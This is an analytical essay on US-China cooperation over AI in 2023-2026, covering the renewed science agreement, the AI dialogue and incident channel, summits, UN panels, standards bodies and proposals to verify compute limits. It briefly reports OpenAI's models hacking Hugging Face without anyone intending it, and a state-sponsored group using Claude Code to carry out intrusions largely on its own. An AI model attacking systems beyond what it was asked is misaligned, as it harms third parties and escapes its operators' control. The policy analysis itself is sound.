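The two governments usually renewed the agreement about every five years. In 2023 and 2024 they could agree only on six-month extensions, and they signed a new version in December 2024. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the new version covers only basic research and excludes work on critical and emerging technologies, which in American policy include AI. According to CSIS, it now applies only to work between governments. At American request, it also has an annex on sharing data and a clause against arbitrarily detaining visiting researchers or barring them from leaving.

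The narrower agreement requires less trust, because each side now risks less by cooperating. But it also no longer covers the fields in which the two sides would learn the most about each other's intentions. CSIS suggests that American negotiators may have accepted the narrower scope partly to reduce opposition at home.

The renewal runs for five years from 27 August 2024, according to City News Service, a Shanghai outlet, so the agreement is still in force in 2026. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) says cooperation continues mainly on non-sensitive research. But China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has added some of China's most prominent universities to a research-security blacklist. The congressional report *Containment Breach* accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research through joint work. Hecker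 says it sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report".

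## Talks between the United States and China on AI

The science agreement that the United States and China renewed in December 2024 leaves out AI, so the two governments have had to discuss AI separately. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, the two governments opened a regular dialogue and agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. At the time, the United States was still limiting China's access to American chips and accusing Chinese groups of stealing American AI.

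### From Geneva to Beijing

The Geneva meeting dealt mainly with military uses of AI. In the Brookings Institution article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think it stalled because the two delegations had different expertise. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts. China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the talks drifted towards politics and trade.

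In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government made its policy depend on the other's. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two governments negotiated only when and where to make the announcement. The statement is weak evidence of good intentions, because a hostile government has as much reason as a well-meaning one to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war. But each side did learn from it that the other saw the danger, which is useful if each fears that the other will automate first.

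Interest in official talks revived after 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the model found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but set up a project to help selected organisations protect their systems. The project has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations first selected was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

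Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping such models away from non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which is a much looser commitment.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, during the eighth round of economic consultations and shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York that week and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The trade talks were a convenient setting because the two men already had a working channel. But they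 also put AI safety alongside chips, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that loosening American chip controls was one of Xi's main requests that week.

### Two accounts of one agreement

On 24 September, before the two presidents met, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, Xi said beside him at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) presents Xi's remark as openness to setting boundaries, which Trump had long opposed.

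The two governments published their accounts of the agreement at the end of the visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
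| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Most of these differences are small. For example, a meeting in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese date. The difference in name is odder. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, and that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. But the next day's Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as do later Chinese statements. Outside the administration, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. An official who read the American text in that sense might conclude that the agreement didn't cover an accident with an ordinary model.

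The governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A month later, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). The test-ban talks of 1958 began with a similar disagreement, which later considerably damaged trust between Washington and Moscow.

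### What the incident channel leaves open

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. When they announced the channel, they did not name an office to staff it or say what a government must do when it receives an alert. The naval agreement of 1972, by contrast, listed the acts it forbade and assigned the attachés in each capital to pass on complaints.

Two recent events show why the definition of a reportable incident matters. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Beijing might reasonably want to know when an American system attacks a company without anyone intending it, but it is unclear whether Washington would have to report it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets. The tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself,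 and about four of the intrusions succeeded. No government is likely to use the channel to report its own spying. Companies also run most of these systems, so a government can warn only about accidents that a company has noticed and reported.

Even so, a channel for warnings could prevent a dangerous misreading. Suppose an AI system operating from China disrupts part of the American power grid, and American officials think there is a 0.5 probability that Beijing ordered it. They expect Beijing to send a warning with probability 0.8 if it was an accident, and a false warning with probability 0.4 if it was an attack, to cover its tracks. By Bayes' rule, a warning lowers the probability of an attack to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33. Silence raises it to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75.

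If nobody had defined an incident, Chinese officials might decide that a real accident did not qualify, or argue about whose job it was to call. The probability of a warning after an accident would fall to 0.45. The probability of an attack would then be 0.47 after a warning and 0.52 after silence, so the channel would give the Americans almost no information.

The example also shows a risk of a well-defined channel. Once both sides expect warnings, a government that fails to send one looks guilty, even if it did not know about the accident. The Americans would need some idea of how closely Beijing watches its companies before they could judge what its silence meant.

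In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

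### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Chinese accounts of the meeting included one sentence on AI. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Two months before the meeting, Trump had written that America's guardrail was its Department of Justice.

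Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, the understanding is much broader than the November 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But only Bessent has publicly described it. Xinhua's report does not mention military AI, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

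Bessent also described the understanding in two ways in the same interview, once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only "major" military actions. The broader version would rule out a ship's defences shooting down a missile before a sailor could react. The narrower one would allow this, and perhaps also a swarm of drones that choose their own targets in a battle that a general had ordered. Bessent may have interpreted Xi's general remark about human control as applying to military decisions. If so, both accounts are honest, but the two countries have not agreed on human control of military decisions.

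Some other claims about the talks also come from only one side, including Trump's statement that China wanted to leave AI alone and the White House's statement that Xi had accepted the term "super intelligence". Chinese officials have not contradicted them in public, perhaps because they did not think the wording was worth a quarrel with Trump.

Before the trip, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Xinhua did not mention a session of the dialogue in its account, so it is unclear whether the presidents' conversation counted as the exchange due in November or whether officials were to hold that exchange separately. The presidents are due to meet next in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

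### Chips and accusations

The United States restricts the AI chips that its companies may sell to China. In November the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200. Bessent said that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind. In June 2026 the American government extended its controls to AI models and ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5. China has also proposed export controls on AI technology, so both countries may soon restrict what they sell to each other.

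Accusations continued alongside the summits. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the time of the Beijing meeting, a White House memo by Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

Chip controls affect the two sides' willingness to cooperate in opposite ways. An American official who believes that the controls keep China behind has less to fear from being cheated, and so needs less trust to make an agreement. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, says that they do not "preclude" cooperation on AI safety. But to a Chinese official, the same controls look like evidence that the United States wants to hold China back. Cooperation requires both sides to be willing, so controls that reassure Washington but make Beijing more suspicious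 may do little to bring it about.

The presidents have tried to keep the disputes apart from the friendlier subjects. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, who suggests that starting with something easier, such as farm trade, could also build mutual trust. Farm trade may improve the mood, but China would buy American crops for its own reasons whatever it planned to do with AI, so the purchases are little evidence of its intentions on AI.

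### Four views of what the talks can achieve

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) thinks that the talks do not need trust. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two governments would meet to exchange methods and learn what each is doing. Without this information, he argues, leaders on each side will assume that the other has given up on safety to win the race.

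Sheehan hopes these talks will make each side more confident that the other understands the technology, which is different from trusting the other side or being confident that it will comply. An American official cannot know whether a Chinese counterpart's promises are sincere, but can usually tell in conversation whether the counterpart has thought hard about a risk, because technical competence is difficult to fake in front of experts. As Sheehan says, such competence does not guarantee action, since a government may understand a danger and still accept it to get ahead.

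Sheehan's approach, parallel action, works best where a safety measure benefits a country whatever its rival does. Suppose that testing a model before release brings a country a benefit of 5 from avoided accidents and a loss of 3 from delay. The country should then test whether or not its rival does. Suppose instead that holding back a powerful model brings the same benefit of 5, but a loss of 3 if the rival also holds back and 8 if the rival races ahead. The net result is either 2 or −3, so holding back is better than releasing the model only if the country thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 0.6. Parallel action can therefore secure testing, but not restraint in releasing powerful models. Sheehan accepts that his approach may prove insufficient, and regards binding agreements as a later bonus.

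MacCarthy and Schonander borrow Sheehan's idea of parallel work but arrange it in stages. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly on a short list of problems: cyberattacks, AI help in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. Limits on releasing models might follow, but only after "a gradual process of confidence-building" had restored a minimum of trust. They would keep chip controls out of the talks. They would also not press China to stop publishing its models openly, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies.

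In July they thought it too ambitious to expect a crisis-management mechanism with agreed red lines, as the analyst Paul Triolo had suggested. About ten weeks later the governments agreed on a channel, but without red lines. A more serious problem is that the two authors do not explain how exchanging best practices would raise trust. A hostile government would also send experts to such meetings, if only to learn American methods. The exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories went further, and they ended after the Cox Report.

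Chinese writers often start from China's exclusion. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that China widely sees the American-led framework for AI as a closed system of rules and alliances in which talk of security hides a plan to contain China. The complaint has some basis, since China was not among the ten or so governments that set up an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander also regret its absence. But China has since started its own body, which includes no major Western democracy.

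Xiao adds that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can gradually build trust, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition for cooperating at all. On the Chinese view, an American proposal for joint institutions in a sensitive field seems more risky than useful when distrust is deep. This difference may help explain why the two sides wanted different agendas for their naval talks after 1998. It is a generalisation, though, and Moscow took a similar position on the test ban.

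It is hard to see how two distrustful states could begin talks if trust had to come first. Xiao argues that AI is dangerous enough to justify an exception. The essay recommends exchanging information about AI failures and accidents, discussing misuse, and opening channels for use in a crisis. These steps are meant to make miscalculation less likely, not to create trust. Sheehan's recommendations are similar, although the two writers disagree about who is to blame for the distrust.

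Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, oppose any arms control for AI. They argue that China would sign an agreement and cheat. American courts and agencies would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. China is behind in both advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from anything that slowed the United States. They also think nobody could detect the cheating, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see.

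This argument fits Soviet conduct well under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, but badly under the INF Treaty, which had them. It therefore depends mostly on whether anyone can verify limits on AI. It also applies much more to limits than to the present talks. An agreement to exchange warnings does not slow American companies, and if one government cheats by staying silent, the other is no worse informed than before, provided it does not rely on those warnings.

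Dodge and Hochberg also draw a warning from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Some of the equipment and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. This warning does apply to the talks, because Sheehan and the Brookings authors want the experts to exchange methods.

### What the two sides can safely share

Sheehan suggests comparing how much a method improves safety with how much it improves capability. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

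Invented numbers can illustrate what this comparison assumes. Suppose an accident with a Chinese model would do the United States 1,000 units of harm and has a 4 per cent chance of happening, so the expected harm is 40. Sharing Sheehan's technique would cut this by a quarter, a gain of 10. If the technique also made the model 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of extra Chinese capability did the United States 2 units of harm, the added harm would be 4 and sharing would still be worthwhile. A technique that made the model 5 per cent safer and 10 per cent more capable would not be worth sharing, because it would bring a gain of 2 and harm of 20. An official who thinks each 1 per cent of extra capability does 10 units of harm would refuse to share even Sheehan's technique, because the added harm would be 20. Sheehan's disagreement with Dodge and Hochberg is largely about how much harm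 extra Chinese capability does to the United States.

It is hard to know beforehand how much a safety method will also improve an AI system's capabilities. Researchers developed the method of training models on human ratings partly to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots far more useful. Sheehan warns that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can also come close to working out how to build it. A detailed test of whether a model can help to design a pathogen may show which steps are difficult and what a right answer looks like. Los Alamos faced the same difficulty with warhead safety. Where the details are too sensitive to share, Sheehan suggests that experts discuss their general approach to testing instead.

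Methods for protecting openly published models are a more promising subject. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, and nobody has solved this problem. Almost all of China's models are open, and people in many countries use them, so making them safer would protect Americans directly. Openness can also help defenders. When Hugging Face was under attack, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its staff from using them for defence, so they turned to an open Chinese model.

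Unofficial, or track-two, dialogues have dealt with some of these subjects. The Brookings Institution and the Tsinghua centre where Xiao works have held one on AI and security since 2019. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Sheehan thinks such meetings suit the less sensitive subjects.

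It is difficult to trace how contacts between American and Chinese researchers have influenced their governments. Xiao recalls that researchers from both countries used to meet regularly at the same conferences, and that those contacts led to an early consensus on principles such as "maintaining meaningful human control." Human control is now the one idea about AI that both governments repeat at summits. Officials may have adopted it from the researchers or simply because it was hard to object to.

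Private groups have less freedom to act on advanced AI than the American environmental group had in 1986, when it arranged for seismic stations in Kazakhstan. Amodei was free to refuse the Chinese think tank's request for Mythos in the spring of 2026, but he could not grant such a request on his own now, because the American government restricts Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States.

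## AI rules made in bodies where both rivals sit

American and Chinese officials also meet in larger bodies with dozens of other governments. They have attended the same AI summits and conferences on military AI. Experts from both countries sit on a United Nations panel and the committee that writes technical standards for AI. None of these bodies has made a rule on AI that legally binds both countries.

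### Summits and signatures

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration committed them to little beyond more research and meetings. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading AI companies on testing models before release.

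China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. One Chinese company, Zhipu, joined 15 other companies in promising to publish plans for handling severe risks. The positions reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China was among the 61 countries and blocs that signed the summit statement, while the United States and Britain refused (China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, 2026, a student prize essay). The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the meeting against heavy regulation and against partnerships with authoritarian governments. A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China both signed a voluntary declaration that was largely about spreading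 the benefits of AI.

A separate series of conferences, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), deals with weapons and command. The Netherlands and South Korea started it in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the second conference, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle with Joe Biden two months later, so Beijing's objection must have been to something else, perhaps other parts of the text or the fact that an American ally was the host.

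At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither rival was among them. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each wanted responsible limits but feared accepting limits that its adversaries did not.

| Meeting | Signed by the United States | Signed by China |
|---|---|---|
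| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul (ministers), 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | No | No |

The three texts that both governments signed required very little of them. A hostile government would have signed them as readily as a well-meaning one, so the signatures should hardly change either side's trust in the other. The refusals are not much more informative. Both American refusals came after Donald Trump returned to office with a general dislike of such texts, and neither was a response to anything China had done.

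### Two scientific assessments

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do and the dangers it poses, but recommends no policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About thirty countries, including the United States and China, named people to the panel that advised on the first full edition, published in January 2025. China also backed the second edition, published in February 2026, but the United States declined to.

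The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, along with a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution passed by consensus, but the United States forced a vote the following February, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia.

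The UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They include two Americans and two Chinese, and all serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. They assess existing research and do no experiments of their own. Their first report took three months and came out on 1 July 2026. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in what AI can do, and by the time the evidence on a danger is clear it may be too late to act. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, went further in a press release. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

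A joint assessment could ease the problem in Acharya and Ramsay's model, where each state judges the technology privately, but only if each government accepts the report and knows that the other does too. Governments had asked for the work of the Group of Scientific Experts and nominated the seismologists who did it. Washington has declined to back one of the two AI reports and voted against the membership of the panel that wrote the other. When an American scientist's name appears on a report, Beijing learns what that scientist thinks but very little about the White House's position.

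Some governments also doubt that the panel's members are independent. Ukraine said it abstained in February because the Russian nominee had a managing role in a leading state-owned bank. Song Haitao, who runs an AI research institute in Shanghai, presented the panel's findings on governance in Geneva that July. According to Xinhua, he said that developing countries lack the means to test and audit AI, and that China was working through the UN to help them. Xinhua, a state agency, had its own reasons to pick out the remark about China, but a Chinese official would have said the same thing. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. That would let outsiders check whether a contested sentence came from the research or from a government.

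### The Global Dialogue and the organisation in Shanghai

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. It produced a non-binding 18-page summary by its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how having every country take part lets the UN claim to speak for everyone but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum. Protecting children was one of the themes that stood out. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priorities.

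*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares the statements that governments made in Geneva. The scholars report that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan's statement did not mention human rights either, so the division was not simply between the West and China. The scholars found very little on how to keep AI from threatening peace and security. They thought governments might make commitments on only one theme, access to AI technology.

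Access to AI is a reasonable subject for the UN, but it does little to build trust between the two rivals because they are competing to supply the same countries. An offer of training or cheap models can help Laos or Kenya and also win the supplier a customer.

By November the UN bodies had themselves become a subject of dispute. Russia introduced a draft resolution on the UN's role in non-military AI, which also dealt with support for the panel and the Dialogue. A committee of the General Assembly approved it on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). This time the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia sided with the United States. Washington said that the draft favoured particular technologies, while Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. Most of these opponents had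 supported the panel in February, and they could still do so while voting against the Russian text.

China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty, which makes it more formal than any of the summit texts. But the aims Xinhua lists are general, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and none limits what members may build.

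The United States is not a member, so the organisation cannot give American and Chinese officials a place to meet. The network of AI safety institutes that the United States helped to start has the same problem because it left China out. In December 2025 its members dropped the word "safety" from its name.

### How a draft becomes a standard

A technical standard is an agreed specification that companies and governments may choose to follow. Two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. The American member is a private non-profit that also runs the committee's secretariat, and the Chinese member is a government agency. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, and its chair at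 the time worked for the Chinese company Huawei.

A draft goes through five stages:

1. A member proposes a standard. The others vote on whether to start, and at least five must promise experts.
2. The experts write a working draft. They argue as individuals and don't cast national votes.
3. The national bodies comment on a committee draft until they reach consensus. ISO's rules define this as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, so it does not require unanimity.
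4. All national bodies may vote on the revised draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee members voting approve it and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes that come without technical reasons.
5. If the draft has changed in substance, the members vote once more, under the same thresholds. ISO and IEC then publish the standard and review it within five years.

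Suppose 36 countries vote on a draft, all of them committee members. If nine vote against it, exactly a quarter, it passes, but ten votes against block it. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a veto, so to block a draft, either one must persuade at least nine other countries with technical arguments. At the UN Security Council, by contrast, either one alone could stop an investigation of biological weapons.

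The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation that makes or uses AI should manage that work. The organisation must set a policy, decide who is responsible, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, keep records, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 possible controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. Independent auditors can then certify the organisation. China adopted the text as a national standard in 2024, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

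The standard sets no limit on what a model can do, so a company could follow it carefully and still release something dangerous, as long as it had assessed the risk and recorded its decision. Its auditors also do not inspect governments, so although a certificate gives customers some confidence in how a company is run, it gives the Pentagon almost no confidence about the Chinese army.

These limits are also why rivals who share no treaty can share the standard. Suppose a company sells AI in both countries, earns 10 in each, and pays 2 per audit. If each country has its own standard, the company needs two audits and keeps 16. With a common standard, it needs only one and keeps 18. If China later abandons the common standard, the company is back at 16, the same as without cooperation. In the notation of the first section, *L* is zero, so sharing the standard takes no trust. Trade law also encourages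 shared standards, because members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

Rivals in international standards bodies compete over what goes into a standard. A company whose existing practice becomes the standard has less to change than its competitors. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs agencies to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and China has worked for years to place its experts in them. Both countries still send people, since staying away would leave the drafting to the other.

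Standards for testing models would matter more to security than standards for management. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, lists AI evaluation as an area where the two countries could cooperate, because AI products cross borders and tests will have to work on both sides. He expects this cooperation to be largely technical. Cooperation would be harder if the tests covered cyberattacks or biology, because a good test in those fields can reveal how to build the dangerous ability it measures.

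### Shared vocabulary and rival clubs

People who favour these meetings often argue that much of the distrust comes from misreading. Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, describes a paper by researchers from Cambridge and Beijing, who argued that misunderstanding undermines trust between cultures more than real disagreement does. One of her examples is China's 2017 AI plan. In a widely read translation, China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told an audience that China meant to dominate the industry. Chinese has no articles, so the translator had to choose between "a" and "the". Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, later said that China wanted to be *a* centre of innovation, not *the* centre.

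An invented example shows how much one word could matter. Suppose an American official puts the probability that a rival government means well at 0.4, and thinks a well-meaning government would write "the" with probability 0.2 and a hostile one with probability 0.6. Reading "the" lowers the official's trust to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.36), or 0.18. Reading "a" raises it to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.24), or 0.57. A shared vocabulary would keep an official from reaching the wrong figure by accident, but it would lower trust just as readily if the accurate reading were hostile. A former diplomat has an interest in the gentler reading.

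The most direct attempt at a common vocabulary is a glossary from the unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in national security side by side. Members of the dialogue published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Private foundations fund the dialogue, which has met twelve times. In 2025, after a conference of scientists in Singapore, 88 people from 11 countries signed a list of research priorities for AI safety. China Focus concludes that joint research grew closer while cooperation between the governments broke down, partly because the research never depended on government money or approval.

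This is good evidence that the contacts can survive a bad period, but weaker evidence that they build trust between states. The people who attend already wanted to cooperate, and nobody has measured whether officials who use the glossary think better of the other side. China Focus acknowledges that the work seldom reaches policymakers. No procedure brings the glossary's definitions into American standards, and Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the government's. Mythos did more than these meetings to revive official talks in 2026, though the talks may have been easier to start because the officials' experts already knew one another.

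The opposite view is that governments use the forums to compete. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) reports that critics expect Beijing to use talks as cover for its complaints about export controls. Chinese officials could make a similar charge about safety institutes that left them out. This view has more evidence behind it because it draws on what governments have done. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Trump's science adviser rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed oversight by many states. Each government has preferred the setting that suits it, since China does well at the UN, where many developing countries share its interest in access to technology, and the United States has more leverage when it deals with China alone.

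A government can compete in a forum and still learn from it, as the two navies did while competing at sea. Those officers had a specific rule and a yearly meeting about who had broken it, and the AI forums mostly lack both. Werbach argues that American withdrawal increases China's influence in international bodies but may also make those bodies matter less. If so, China could win most of the votes on AI and still need American agreement to control the most dangerous systems.

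## Proposals for checking an agreement on AI

The United States and China have not agreed to limit the AI that either may build, but interest in how inspectors might check such a limit has grown. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

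Two long studies set out the options. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could check each other if a well-funded government were trying to cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent ways to detect a violation. Both studies concentrate on compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI models. The simplest rule to picture is an agreed cap on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

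| Mechanism | What it would show | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and data centres | What a state admits to owning | Location and size of data centres | Possible now |
| Inspection of data centres | How many chips are there, and whether any leave | Layout and security of the sites | Possible now, if the host allows it |
| Features built into chips | What each chip ran, and roughly where it is | Models and code, if the security fails | Limited versions exist, but secure ones need years of work |
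| Devices attached to chips | Whether activity fits the declared work | Little from power meters, more from taps on data | Needs development |
| Records of training runs | Whether the declared training took place | Models, data and code | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any violation | Whatever the staff know | Possible now |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Whatever the spies find | Available now |

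### Counting the chips

Baker and colleagues propose that each side first declare its large data centres, meaning those with the computing power of thousands of advanced chips, and what it used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rule, that the known data centres did no other work, and that there were no hidden ones. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so all four would have to be reliable.

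A list of data centres would help a rival choose targets in a war, but the United States and the Soviet Union took the same risk when they exchanged the coordinates of their missile bases. A list of what the chips in them are doing is far more sensitive, because inspectors could check it only with access to training data, code and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model.

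Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. To find chips missing from this count, inspectors would trace chips from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret buildings because only a few companies make the chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

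### Finding out what the chips do

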